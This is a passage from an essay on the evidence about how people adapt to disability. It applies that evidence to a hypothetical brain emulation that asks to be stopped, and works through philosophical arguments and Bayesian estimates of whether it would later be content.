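Oswald and Powdthavee think Lucas's statistical method explains most of the disagreement, though they admit they can't be certain. They say his method resembles what economists call random effects, which draws partly on comparisons between different people. They prefer fixed effects, which compares each person only with himself in other years. When they used random effects on the British data, they found no adaptation either.

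An invented example shows how this can happen. A cheerful woman falls from 6 to 5 when she becomes disabled, and a year later she is no longer disabled. A gloomier man falls from 4 to 3, stays disabled and climbs back to 3.5. The average is 4 for people in their first year of disability but 3.5 for people disabled longer, because only the man is left in that group. The lower average makes it look as if disability gets harder to bear with time, even though the man has regained half of what he lost.

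There is evidence that real samples are lopsided in this way. In *The dynamic effects of becoming disabled on work, wages and wellbeing*, Dickson, Skinner and Forrester-Jones (2024) analysed 27 years of British panel data and found that people who become disabled, and those who stay disabled for longer, tend to be worse off beforehand. Comparing a person with himself is the better way to tell whether he recovers. But it doesn't settle everything, since Oswald and Powdthavee also report some adaptation in the German data using a multilevel method, the type Lucas used.

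Pagán-Rodríguez (2011), in *Onset of disability and life satisfaction*, found fuller adaptation than either. Using fixed effects on the German panel, he found that working-age men who became disabled eventually returned to the satisfaction of men without disabilities. This result calls for some caution because his measure of disability included people's satisfaction with their health, according to Jones, Mavromaras and colleagues (2018) in *The dynamic effect of disability on work and subjective well-being*. A man who had accepted his condition might therefore be less likely to count as disabled.

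None of this supports the popular misreading of Brickman's study, that people return to their earlier happiness after a disabling injury. Lucas found almost no recovery in life satisfaction after long-term disability. In Oswald and Powdthavee's main estimates, about two thirds of the loss in life satisfaction remained after three years of severe disability.

### Disabilities that last

An average for "disability" can mislead, partly because most people picture something permanent, whereas the disabilities people report in surveys often go away. In the British data that Dickson and colleagues used, someone who reported a disability at one interview reported it again at the next only 57 per cent of the time.

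Jones and colleagues dealt with this by sorting 2,191 Australians who became disabled between 2001 and 2013 according to how many times they reported the disability. About 30 per cent reported it only once, 28 per cent two or three times, and the rest at least four times. The researchers then divided this last group by how much the condition limited the person's work. Of the whole sample, 23 per cent had a disability that was both chronic and severe.

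People whose disability lasted one year recovered their life satisfaction quickly and completely. People with a chronic and severe disability showed little sign of recovery even after ten years. Averaging the two groups would suggest partial adaptation, which neither group showed.

This evidence is discouraging for someone in Cowart's position, but the way people were grouped by severity makes it look a little worse than it is. Jones and colleagues based severity on people's own ratings, given after onset, of how much their condition limited the amount of work they could do. A blind man who retrains and finds a job may give a low rating and be placed in the milder group. The severe group would then exclude the people who adapted best in practice.

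Two more recent studies are larger. *Adaptation in life satisfaction and self-assessed health to disability*, which covers more than 9,000 Britons with a new long-standing illness or disability, again finds large initial falls in health and well-being, and describes the earlier evidence on adaptation as inconclusive. Dickson and colleagues defined onset more strictly, as two years without a disability followed by two years with one, and used a questionnaire about psychological distress instead of life satisfaction. After allowing for people's earlier disadvantages, they still found that becoming and staying disabled did significant harm across the outcomes they studied, including work, wages and well-being.

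In *An investigation of the longitudinal trajectory patterns of health-related quality of life*, Hashmi, Keating and colleagues (2024) followed, for up to ten years, 3,724 Australians who reported a disability in 2011. They grouped them by the pattern of their quality-of-life scores over that time. A third had high scores throughout, 36.5 per cent had low scores throughout, 18.9 per cent started in the middle and improved, and 11.6 per cent started fairly well and declined.

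Roughly seven in ten stayed near where they began, but this doesn't show that they never adapted. Many had probably been disabled for years by 2011, and the study has no scores from before their disabilities, so any fall and recovery may already have been over.

Hashmi and colleagues hoped to test the disability paradox, but their measure isn't well suited to it. The score combines six areas, including physical functioning, pain and mental health, so a contented person who can't walk loses points for not walking. The low group could therefore include people who would have told Albrecht and Devlieger that their lives were good.

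### Who recovers poorly

Severity is the most consistent predictor of changes in well-being. In a thesis on British panel data, Poole (2022) measured severity by counting the areas of life in which a person had substantial difficulty, and found that it affected well-being more than any other factor he examined. Even a short disability, if severe, was associated with a fall in well-being of about half a point on a 7-point scale in its first year.

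The evidence on pain comes mainly from studies that questioned people only once, such as Albrecht and Devlieger's, in which the unhappier respondents often reported pain. Chronic pain very likely slows recovery, but a one-time survey can't rule out that unhappy people notice their pain more.

Isolation has the same difficulty. In *Explaining the disability paradox*, Fellinghauer, Reinhardt and colleagues (2012) mapped the links between impairment, everyday limitations and self-rated health in a survey of 18,760 Swiss residents. Impairment and pain had no direct link with poor self-rated health. They were linked to it indirectly, through circumstances such as social support, marriage, age and paid work, and then through what people were unable to do. Having someone to turn to and not feeling lonely were part of this indirect link, but the number of visits and phone calls was not. A person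 can evidently have many visitors and still lack support. He may also feel unsupported because he is depressed, and one survey can't show whether the depression or the lack of support came first.

The evidence on whether money helps is mixed. Hashmi and colleagues found that richer people were less likely to be in the low group, but Oswald and Powdthavee found no reliable evidence that a higher income lessened the impact of disability. They cite American research in which savings did lessen it for people nearing retirement. Savings may be the better measure, since people who lose their job often lose their income too.

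Loss of work is a more likely explanation. Jones and colleagues estimate that ten years after the start of a chronic and severe disability, a person's chance of being employed was still 36 percentage points lower. In the British equations, people without a disability scored 0.29 points lower when unemployed than when they had a job, compared with an initial drop of 0.60 points for severe disability. Everyone Oswald and Powdthavee counted as disabled was out of work, so a fair part of the effect they measured may come from losing a job. People also seem to adapt badly to unemployment, which might help explain why the recovery was incomplete.

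*Personality prior to disability determines adaptation* followed 307 people who became disabled within four years and found that those who had been more agreeable beforehand recovered faster and more completely. Age may also matter. Hashmi and colleagues cite research that found steeper falls among people who became disabled when young or old than in middle age, and Cowart was twenty-five.

A hospital can treat a patient's pain, though it can't change his age or temperament, and others can help him find company and work, as people did for Larry McAfee. If pain, company and work do affect recovery, anyone who uses the average to forecast a patient's recovery is also predicting how much help he will get.

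### People who leave the survey

Panel studies lose participants every year. Hashmi and colleagues had lost about a third of their sample by the end, and such losses can make it look as if people recovered when they didn't.

A group's average can rise after disability even if nobody in it has adapted, because unhappy people may drop out of the study. Suppose ten people all score 7 before they become disabled. Afterwards six score 6 and four score 3, an average of 4.8. A year later nobody feels any different, but two of the low scorers have died or moved into a nursing home, and the remaining eight average 5.25. The adapted fraction, the share of the initial drop that has been regained, is then about 20 per cent. If the happiest people had left instead, perhaps because they were too busy to answer questionnaires, the average would have fallen.

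Oswald and Powdthavee found that, in their British data, neither newly disabled people nor people with low satisfaction were significantly more likely to drop out the following year. The rise among the 61 can't come from a changing group either, because the averages cover the same people each year. But the 61 include only people who lived and kept answering for five years, so, like the burn studies, this result covers only survivors.

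Their other results suggest that dropout affects the estimates of adaptation, but don't show in which direction. People who answered every year adapted more than the full sample did in Britain, and less in Germany.

### Injuries like Cowart's

Very few people in these surveys are likely to have been hurt as badly as Cowart. The British definition of severe disability covers both a woman whose arthritis prevents her from working and climbing stairs and a man who has lost his eyes and nearly all his fingers. The average for that group mostly reflects people like her.

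General surveys also have trouble reaching people with the most severe disabilities. The British panel began with people in private households, so it left out anyone already living in a nursing home. Jamoom, Horner-Johnson and colleagues (2008), in *Age at disability onset and self-reported health status*, used an American telephone survey and acknowledge that it missed people in institutions, deaf people and some of those whose disabilities made it hard to answer the phone. Cowart fitted all three descriptions to some degree in 1974.

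Even a panel study that included Cowart would have given a misleading picture of his life. Three years after the explosion, he would have shown almost no adaptation. A follow-up as long as Lucas's in Germany, which averaged about seven years, would have ended around the time White treated his insomnia. By 1996, when Cowart was a trial lawyer, Oswald and Powdthavee would not have counted him as disabled, because their definition required people to be out of work.

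These panels are a poor way to find out how common late recoveries like his are. Jones and colleagues followed some people for ten years and saw little sign of recovery in the severe group as a whole, but a few people could still have improved a great deal while others got worse.

### How a real loss fits with the paradox

The lasting losses in panel studies don't contradict the disability paradox, because outsiders can exaggerate a loss that is real.

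The woman whose satisfaction went from 7.0 to 5.8 and then to 6.2 had a lasting loss of 0.8 points. A neighbour who guessed that she would end up at 3.0 would have expected a lasting loss of 4 points, five times the true one. He would also be wrong to conclude from his mistake that she had lost nothing. The healthy people in the dialysis study exaggerated in the same way as the neighbour's guess.

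Response shift could still hide part of the loss if disabled people come to give a worse life the same score they once gave a better one. Oswald and Powdthavee reply that people who had fully reset their scales would report no lasting loss, but the people in their study did report one. This is a good answer to the claim that the scores mean nothing, but people may still have partly reset their scales, in which case the true loss is larger than the surveys show.

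In the same equations, three years of severe disability was associated with a lasting loss of 0.41 points, compared with 0.35 for being widowed. Widowhood is a serious misfortune, but people don't generally conclude that a widow would be better off dead.

The comparison is between averages, though, and some people are much worse off. Severely disabled people in the British data had a mean score of 4.05, almost exactly the middle of the scale, and their scores varied more widely than other people's. Many of them must have been dissatisfied with their lives. If a patient expects to be one of them, a doctor can't use the surveys to prove him wrong.

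The surveys also can't show at what score a life stops being worth living, because a satisfaction scale has no point that marks a life as no better than death. The health score that Hashmi and colleagues used sets death at 0, but the lowest score it can give a living person is about 0.3, so it could not have recorded a life worse than death.

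## What a first emulation's request to be stopped would predict

Imagine a woman called Joan, sixty-eight and dying of cancer. She agrees that after her death a company may scan her brain and run a model of it on a computer. The scan destroys the brain. Months later, engineers start the emulation in a simulated room with a simulated body. Its sight and hearing are tolerable, but its sense of touch is bad. It feels pressure on its hands half a second late and nothing across its back. Its left leg prickles constantly because someone guessed wrong about how to feed signals into that part of the model. It remembers Joan's life and talks as she did. After five hours it asks the engineers to stop it for good.

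One engineer has read that 92 per cent of survivors in a study of severe spinal cord injury were glad to be alive. She suggests giving the emulation a year, which assumes that one asking to stop on its first day has a good chance of being content later.

Unlike Cowart's doctors, the engineers can also save the emulation's state, stop running it, and restart it later from the same moment. It would feel nothing while stopped, so they don't have to choose immediately between deleting it and making it endure another year. But it asked never to wake up in that body again, and as long as the saved file exists, someone could wake it there ten years later.

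### Where emulation research stands

Nobody can emulate a human brain yet. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), no method could simultaneously record the individual firings of more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain. Researchers have complete wiring diagrams, called connectomes, for a nematode worm and the adult fruit fly. The largest piece of human brain mapped in such detail is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 per cent of the whole. Researchers have fully checked 104 of the roughly 16,000 cells in that piece. Supercomputers have run models approaching the size of a human brain, but with much simplified neurons and mainly to test whether the hardware could run them.

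Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which only has to match what the original does, from an emulation, which has to do it through the same internal causes. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It can imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably invent an answer. If such a model of Joan typed "please stop", it would tell us very little about how a copy of her brain would feel in a year.

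The difference is hard to see from outside. In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, announced that it had "uploaded" a fruit fly. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* describes a model with more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, connected to a virtual fly body. The Transmitter's *Digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models* reports that two weeks later the biologist Bing Wen Brunton and her team showed that they could train a model based on a worm's connectome to move a fly's body too. So lifelike movement is poor evidence of a faithful copy. Carboncopies, a non-profit that promotes brain emulation, responded to Eon's claim by calling for careful definitions and agreed criteria for success. Eon next aims to emulate a mouse brain, and eventually one on a human scale, according to Futurism.

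Two of the weaknesses that Zanichelli and colleagues found in current models matter for Joan's emulation. Most models leave out neuromodulation, in which chemicals such as dopamine change how whole groups of neurons respond. Researchers also don't yet routinely connect their models to a body and an environment. If the first human emulations have the same weaknesses, we should expect their faults to include a disordered mood and a poor sense of touch.

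### What philosophers have written about emulations in distress

In *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), the philosopher Anders Sandberg proposed a principle of analogy for judging how people treat virtual animals. BioEdge's *Great suffering software!* quotes his advice to assume that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original and to treat it accordingly. He argued that if we may not switch off a human in a given condition, we may not switch off an emulation in the same condition. He foresaw that this could leave the world with many emulation "patients" who had no realistic chance of a cure.

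In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg said that early scans might be flawed and produce brain-damaged emulations that we would have a duty to look after. In a talk covered by io9's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, he also said that some emulations might have rights and yet "have existences not worth experiencing". He asked when we should shut them down, and whether we should store them indefinitely instead.

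Sandberg's analogy gives a different result when the emulation itself asks to stop. A living patient with decision-making capacity may refuse a ventilator, as Ms B did, and an emulation depends on its computer at least as completely as Ms B depended on her ventilator. If Joan's emulation has capacity, treating it like its biological counterpart would mean granting the request. The io9 article's proposed rights for emulations include a right not to be shut down against one's will. They don't include a separate right to be shut down on request, although the proposed right of self-determination might cover that.

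In *Sims and Vulnerability*, Chomanski (2022) assumes for the sake of argument that engineers can prevent gratuitous suffering, but argues that creating emulations would still be troubling because they would be at their creators' mercy. He borrows a definition under which you are vulnerable to someone if you lack something you need to flourish, only that person can provide it, and they are free to withhold it. He gives the example of a device hidden in someone's body that lets another person change their moods or kill them by pressing a button.

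The danger in Chomanski's example is that someone will press the button. Joan's emulation has the opposite problem, because it wants to be stopped and needs the engineers to stop it. Cowart was in a similar position on the burn ward when he needed his doctors' staff to help him telephone a lawyer.

Chomanski thinks that competing institutions would protect emulations better than a single central authority. A choice of hospitals let Ms B move to one that would honour her request, but it also let Cowart's mother move him to one that would not honour his. An emulation that wants to be stopped benefits from competition only if it, rather than its owner, can choose who runs it.

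Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine a company that builds an emulation called Emma from scans of thousands of volunteers, then tests and alters her until her goals suit its own. They list ten ways this could wrong her, including destruction, suffering, deception, brainwashing and confinement. Emma is less like a burn patient than Joan's emulation is, because Emma was not made from a single person with an earlier life.

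Bradley and Saad also reject the defence that enough later pleasure would make up for the harm. They follow the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who observes that you can't justify punching a colleague on the grounds that you once supported her pay rise. If that is right, the engineers might have wronged Joan's emulation by refusing to stop it, even if it is content a year later. Bradley and Saad do allow that destruction might be a lesser misfortune for some Emmas than continuing to exist.

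None of these arguments is about whether an emulation that asked to be stopped would later be glad that nobody had listened. Sandberg comes closest to the engineers' problem when he asks about shutting an emulation down, but he is asking what we owe a damaged emulation. Answering that requires an estimate of how the emulation's life would go, and the only evidence for such an estimate comes from humans.

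### Pain and expected misery

Joan's emulation might have asked to stop because it can't bear the prickling in its leg for another ten minutes, or because it can bear the prickling but dreads spending years in a body that can't feel a chair against its back. As with Cowart's refusals, the research on adaptation bears on the dread but hardly on the pain, because being happy a year later wouldn't show that the emulation had been wrong about the prickling.

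The engineers should therefore ask which it is. They could then try to stop the prickling and ask again. Stopping it might be far easier than controlling a burn patient's pain, because if the cause is a bad input signal, they can switch the signal off. For emulated animals, Sandberg has suggested virtual painkillers or leaving out the pain systems.

An emulation's pain might also be much harder to relieve. If the fault lies within the model of the brain, cutting the signal from the leg may do nothing, just as an amputee can feel pain in a missing limb. Bradley and Saad think that building Emma with a disabled pain centre would probably impair her ability to function. They also point out that an emulation may enter brain states outside the normal human range, and that neuroscientists could not reliably tell whether it was suffering in those states. They add that a company has more incentive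 to prevent the appearance of suffering than to prevent suffering itself.

If the engineers can't relieve the pain, the human studies give them no good reason to make the emulation endure it. Even Burt thought a doctor who couldn't control the pain should accept the patient's refusal. Burn doctors could say that the patient had to stay alive, and therefore in pain, while they looked for a better drug, but Joan's engineers can pause the emulation and look for the fault while it feels nothing.

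### Whether an emulation could adapt

Suppose they fix the leg, and the emulation still wants to stop because it can't imagine living like this. Its request now depends on a forecast, and the engineer's advice to wait a year becomes more plausible. But the people who adapted in the human studies had considerable advantages, many of which an early emulation might lack.

An emulation would have to be able to learn in order to adapt to its condition. In a living brain, connections between neurons strengthen, weaken, grow and disappear with experience. Zanichelli and colleagues describe models that range from those in which nothing changes, through those with only short-term changes, to those in which connections grow and are pruned. An emulation near the bottom of that range might hold a conversation and suffer but be unable to get used to anything. If it couldn't form lasting memories, its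 condition would seem new to it every day.

Engineers could easily miss this fault. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional tests to guide complex "fidelity" tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, note that some brain processes take less than a millisecond, while learning takes days to years. Most recordings that researchers use to check models last minutes or hours. A model could therefore pass every test of how Joan's brain reacts and still be wrong about how it changes. By contrast, Cowart's burns destroyed his eyes and fingers but left him able to learn the law.

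Adaptation also takes time, and an emulation's subjective time may differ from clock time. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) hold that a digital mind's subjective time is proportional to the speed of its computation. Bradley and Saad mention a supercomputer model of the cerebellum, which contains most of the brain's neurons, that ran 600 times more slowly than the activity it modelled. At that speed, the seven years that Cowart needed would take 4,200 years. An emulation running a hundred times faster than life would get through the seven years in less than four weeks. The engineers might then feel that they were asking it to wait less than a month, but if Bostrom and Shulman are right, it would experience all seven years.

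The time for adjustment also has to be continuous. The company in Bradley and Saad's story often erases Emma's memory or returns her to an earlier, more productive state. If Joan's engineers restored their emulation from its first-day backup whenever something went wrong, it would lose any adjustment it had made, and it could go through hundreds of bad first weeks without ever reaching a second year. Emma's owners also don't let her sleep, because running a sleeping worker costs money. Cowart's recovery began when White treated his insomnia, so an emulation that never sleeps would be unlikely to recover the same way.

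People who adapt often find new things to care about, as Cowart did in trial work. Joan's emulation can see and hear, so it can still read, listen to music, argue and study most subjects. Cowart had lost his sight, so in that respect the emulation starts better off. But he could choose to go to law school, whereas Emma can't own property or make contracts, and her designers give her an aversion to reflecting on her own values. An emulation with so little say in what it does might have plenty of tasks and still not find a goal of its own.

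The emulation would also need company. Joan's daughter might visit every week, or she might regard the emulation as a recording and stay away. If it ran at one six-hundredth of normal speed, an hour's visit would last six seconds for it. Even with devoted visitors, the first emulation could not talk to anyone who had been through the same thing. A newly paralysed man can meet someone who has used a wheelchair for ten years, and such meetings seem to have helped change Larry McAfee's mind. A second copy of Joan would be some company, but it would know no more than the first.

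An emulation could meet all of these conditions if a company built a model that learns, let it sleep, ran it at normal speed and gave it interesting work. So any prediction about Joan's emulation depends partly on how well its owners will treat it. They can't assume it will adapt if they withhold what would help it adapt.

### Waiting for a repair

Joan's engineers will probably tell the emulation that they expect to fix its sense of touch. Even if they are right, the emulation may then see no point in getting used to the one it has. Similarly, patients who thought their colostomies might be reversed did not become more satisfied over six months, while those with permanent colostomies did.

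The emulation's condition may keep changing even if the engineers fulfill their promise. They might install better hands in March, slow the whole body down in April to fix a fault, and replace the hands again in June. Each change may be an improvement, but the emulation would have to adapt to each one. Most people in the surveys of quadriplegia and locked-in syndrome had lived with a fairly stable condition for years, so their contentment is weaker evidence about someone whose body changes every few weeks.

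The colostomy finding is too uncertain for the engineers to base a year's plans on, let alone to justify withholding a repair. They also shouldn't try to help the emulation adapt by telling it that its faults are permanent, which would clearly be the deception on Bradley and Saad's list. They could tell it what they can fix and when they expect to, and let it renew or withdraw its request on that date. No one knows whether it would adapt in the meantime.

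### Contentment by editing

The engineers could also make the emulation content by changing the model directly. Similarly, when Emma's overseers dislike a pattern in her thinking, software adjusts her neural parameters until the pattern disappears, and her new values feel authentic to her. The same method could remove the wish to stop from Joan's emulation in an afternoon. If the engineers then asked whether it was glad that they had kept it running, it would sincerely say yes.

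People who adapt have often learned something true about their new lives, but the edited emulation has learned nothing, and its hands are as bad as before. Its approval is much closer than a survivor's change of mind to the brainwashing that Carter wanted to exclude.

The line isn't always so clear. White also improved Cowart's mood by treating his sleep, and nobody thinks that made his later happiness fake. If Joan's engineers found that a badly set parameter was keeping the emulation awake or in constant dread, correcting it would look more like medicine than brainwashing.

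One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the emulation could still notice if its life were bad. After White's treatment, Cowart could still be miserable about things that warranted it, and he continued to object to what his doctors had done. If Joan's emulation would report the same contentment after the engineers doubled the fault in its hands, its report is evidence only about the edit, not about how good its life is.

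Engineers can get a misleading result without editing anything. Suppose an emulation in Joan's condition has a 10 per cent chance of becoming content, and random differences make the outcome of each run independent. If the company starts twenty copies, the chance that at least one becomes content is 88 per cent (1 − 0.9^20). The company could delete the others and present the contented one to the public. This would repeat the survivors-only problem, except that the company would have chosen the survivor. To know how often waiting works, an outsider would need a record of every run, including those the company stopped, restarted or erased.

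### How much a request changes the odds

The engineers want to know how likely the emulation is to be content later, given that it has asked to stop. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, the answer depends on three numbers. The first is the prior share, which is the proportion of all emulations in this condition, whether or not they ask to stop, that would later be content if kept running. The second is how often the emulations that would later be content ask to stop, and the third is how often the rest do.

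All the figures here are invented. Suppose that 80 of a hundred emulations would later be content, and that 60 per cent of those 80 ask to stop on the first day, as do 90 per cent of the other 20. Then 48 of the first group and 18 of the second ask, which makes 66 requests. An emulation that asks to stop therefore has a 73 per cent chance of later being content, down from 80 per cent before the request.

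Now suppose that 30 of 100 emulations would later be content. Eighteen of those 30 ask to be stopped, and so do 63 of the other 70. Of these 81 requests, 18, or 22 per cent, come from emulations that would later be content.

In both examples, the request multiplies the odds of later contentment by 0.6/0.9, or two thirds. This is weak evidence, because on these numbers most emulations ask to stop on a bad first day whether or not they would later be content. Nearly all the difference between 73 and 22 per cent comes from the prior share.

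The engineers could learn more by curing the prickling, waiting a month and asking again. Suppose that, of the emulations that asked to be stopped on the first day, 20 per cent of those that would later be content still want to be stopped, compared with 80 per cent of the rest.

| Prior share who would later be content | After a request on the first day | After a second request a month later |
|---|---|---|
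| 80% | 73% | 40% |
| 50% | 40% | 14% |
| 30% | 22% | 7% |

The month matters only because, on these assumptions, many of the emulations that will adapt have started to by then. Cowart was still miserable after a year, so if emulations adapt as slowly as he did, a second request after a month would add much less information. The engineers would also have put the emulation through that month to find out whether it would ask again.

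The result also depends on who volunteers. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) argues for a thorough process to choose the first person to emulate. Unlike accident victims, that person would have had time to prepare. In *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey about preserving people for possible revival, one respondent argued that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about emulation would remain enthusiastic by definition. If so, the prior share for enthusiasts would be close to 100 per cent.

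The argument doesn't work, because Joan's enthusiasm was a forecast of how she would feel about a life she had never tried, and a faithful copy of her would also be able to find out that she had been wrong. If anything, a request from an enthusiast should worry the engineers more. Suppose 80 per cent of enthusiasts would later be content, and only 20 per cent of those ask to stop, compared with 90 per cent of the others. An enthusiast who asks to stop then has a 47 per cent chance of later contentment. If the faults are so unpleasant that every emulation asks to stop, the request doesn't change the odds, though it still shows that being in that body is very unpleasant.

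The table also gives only the chances of contentment, so Cowart would count as a success in every row, even though he never approved of being overruled.

### Whether to borrow the human figure

Nobody has run an emulation, so nobody knows what share of them would eventually be content. The engineer who suggested waiting a year used the share among people with spinal cord injuries. If the prior share is 92 per cent and we keep the same invented rates of asking, an emulation that asks to be stopped on its first day would have an 88 per cent chance of later being content.

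She has a serious argument for doing this. An emulation is supposed to work for the same reasons as the original brain, so if Joan would have adapted to numb skin and clumsy hands, a good enough copy of her should adapt to them too. The copy would also share the human tendency to misjudge unfamiliar disabilities. After five hours, it knows little more about its future than the healthy people knew about life on dialysis when they imagined it and expected to be miserable. Its body can also improve in ways Cowart's couldn't, since nobody could give him new eyes.

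She might add that the engineers can't avoid guessing, and that a poor estimate based on human beings could be better than none. If they grant the request and delete the file because they have no evidence about emulations, they may destroy someone who would have had decades of good life.

Studies of paralysed people don't give a single figure to start from. The 92 per cent covers only survivors, whereas at Southport 35 per cent of all the patients whom the centre had ventilated were known to be glad to be alive. Given the same request, starting from 35 per cent instead of 92 lowers the estimated chance that the emulation would be glad to be alive from 88 to 26 per cent, and neither estimate allows for the differences between a person and an emulation.

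Those differences are the more important objection. With a few exceptions, such as the stroke patients, the people in these studies had injuries or illnesses that left their brains largely intact. An early emulation's faults may well be in the brain itself, including the parts that learn and regulate mood. A good enough copy would probably adapt as Joan would have, but the engineers don't know that theirs is good enough, and its poor sense of touch is a reason to doubt it. Unlike people with spinal cord injuries, the emulation also has owners who can erase a bad month or run it without sleep.

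The objections are stronger, but they don't show that Joan's emulation would stay miserable. The human evidence still gives the engineers a reason not to treat its first impression as a reliable forecast. That supports a pause while they look for the fault, and perhaps one more conversation once they have fixed it. It doesn't support telling the emulation that it has an 88 per cent chance of being glad, or keeping it running for a year against its will because of that number.

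Better evidence could come from animals before anyone emulates a person. Researchers could give an emulated mouse and a living one the same loss of feeling in a paw, then see whether the emulated mouse returned to its usual activity at a similar rate. If it didn't, that would be a strong warning that the model couldn't adapt. Recovery would show that the emulated mouse could relearn how to move, but not that a person in its place would come to find life worth living. The experiment also raises an ethical concern, since Sandberg thinks we should assume that an emulated mouse may suffer as a real one does.
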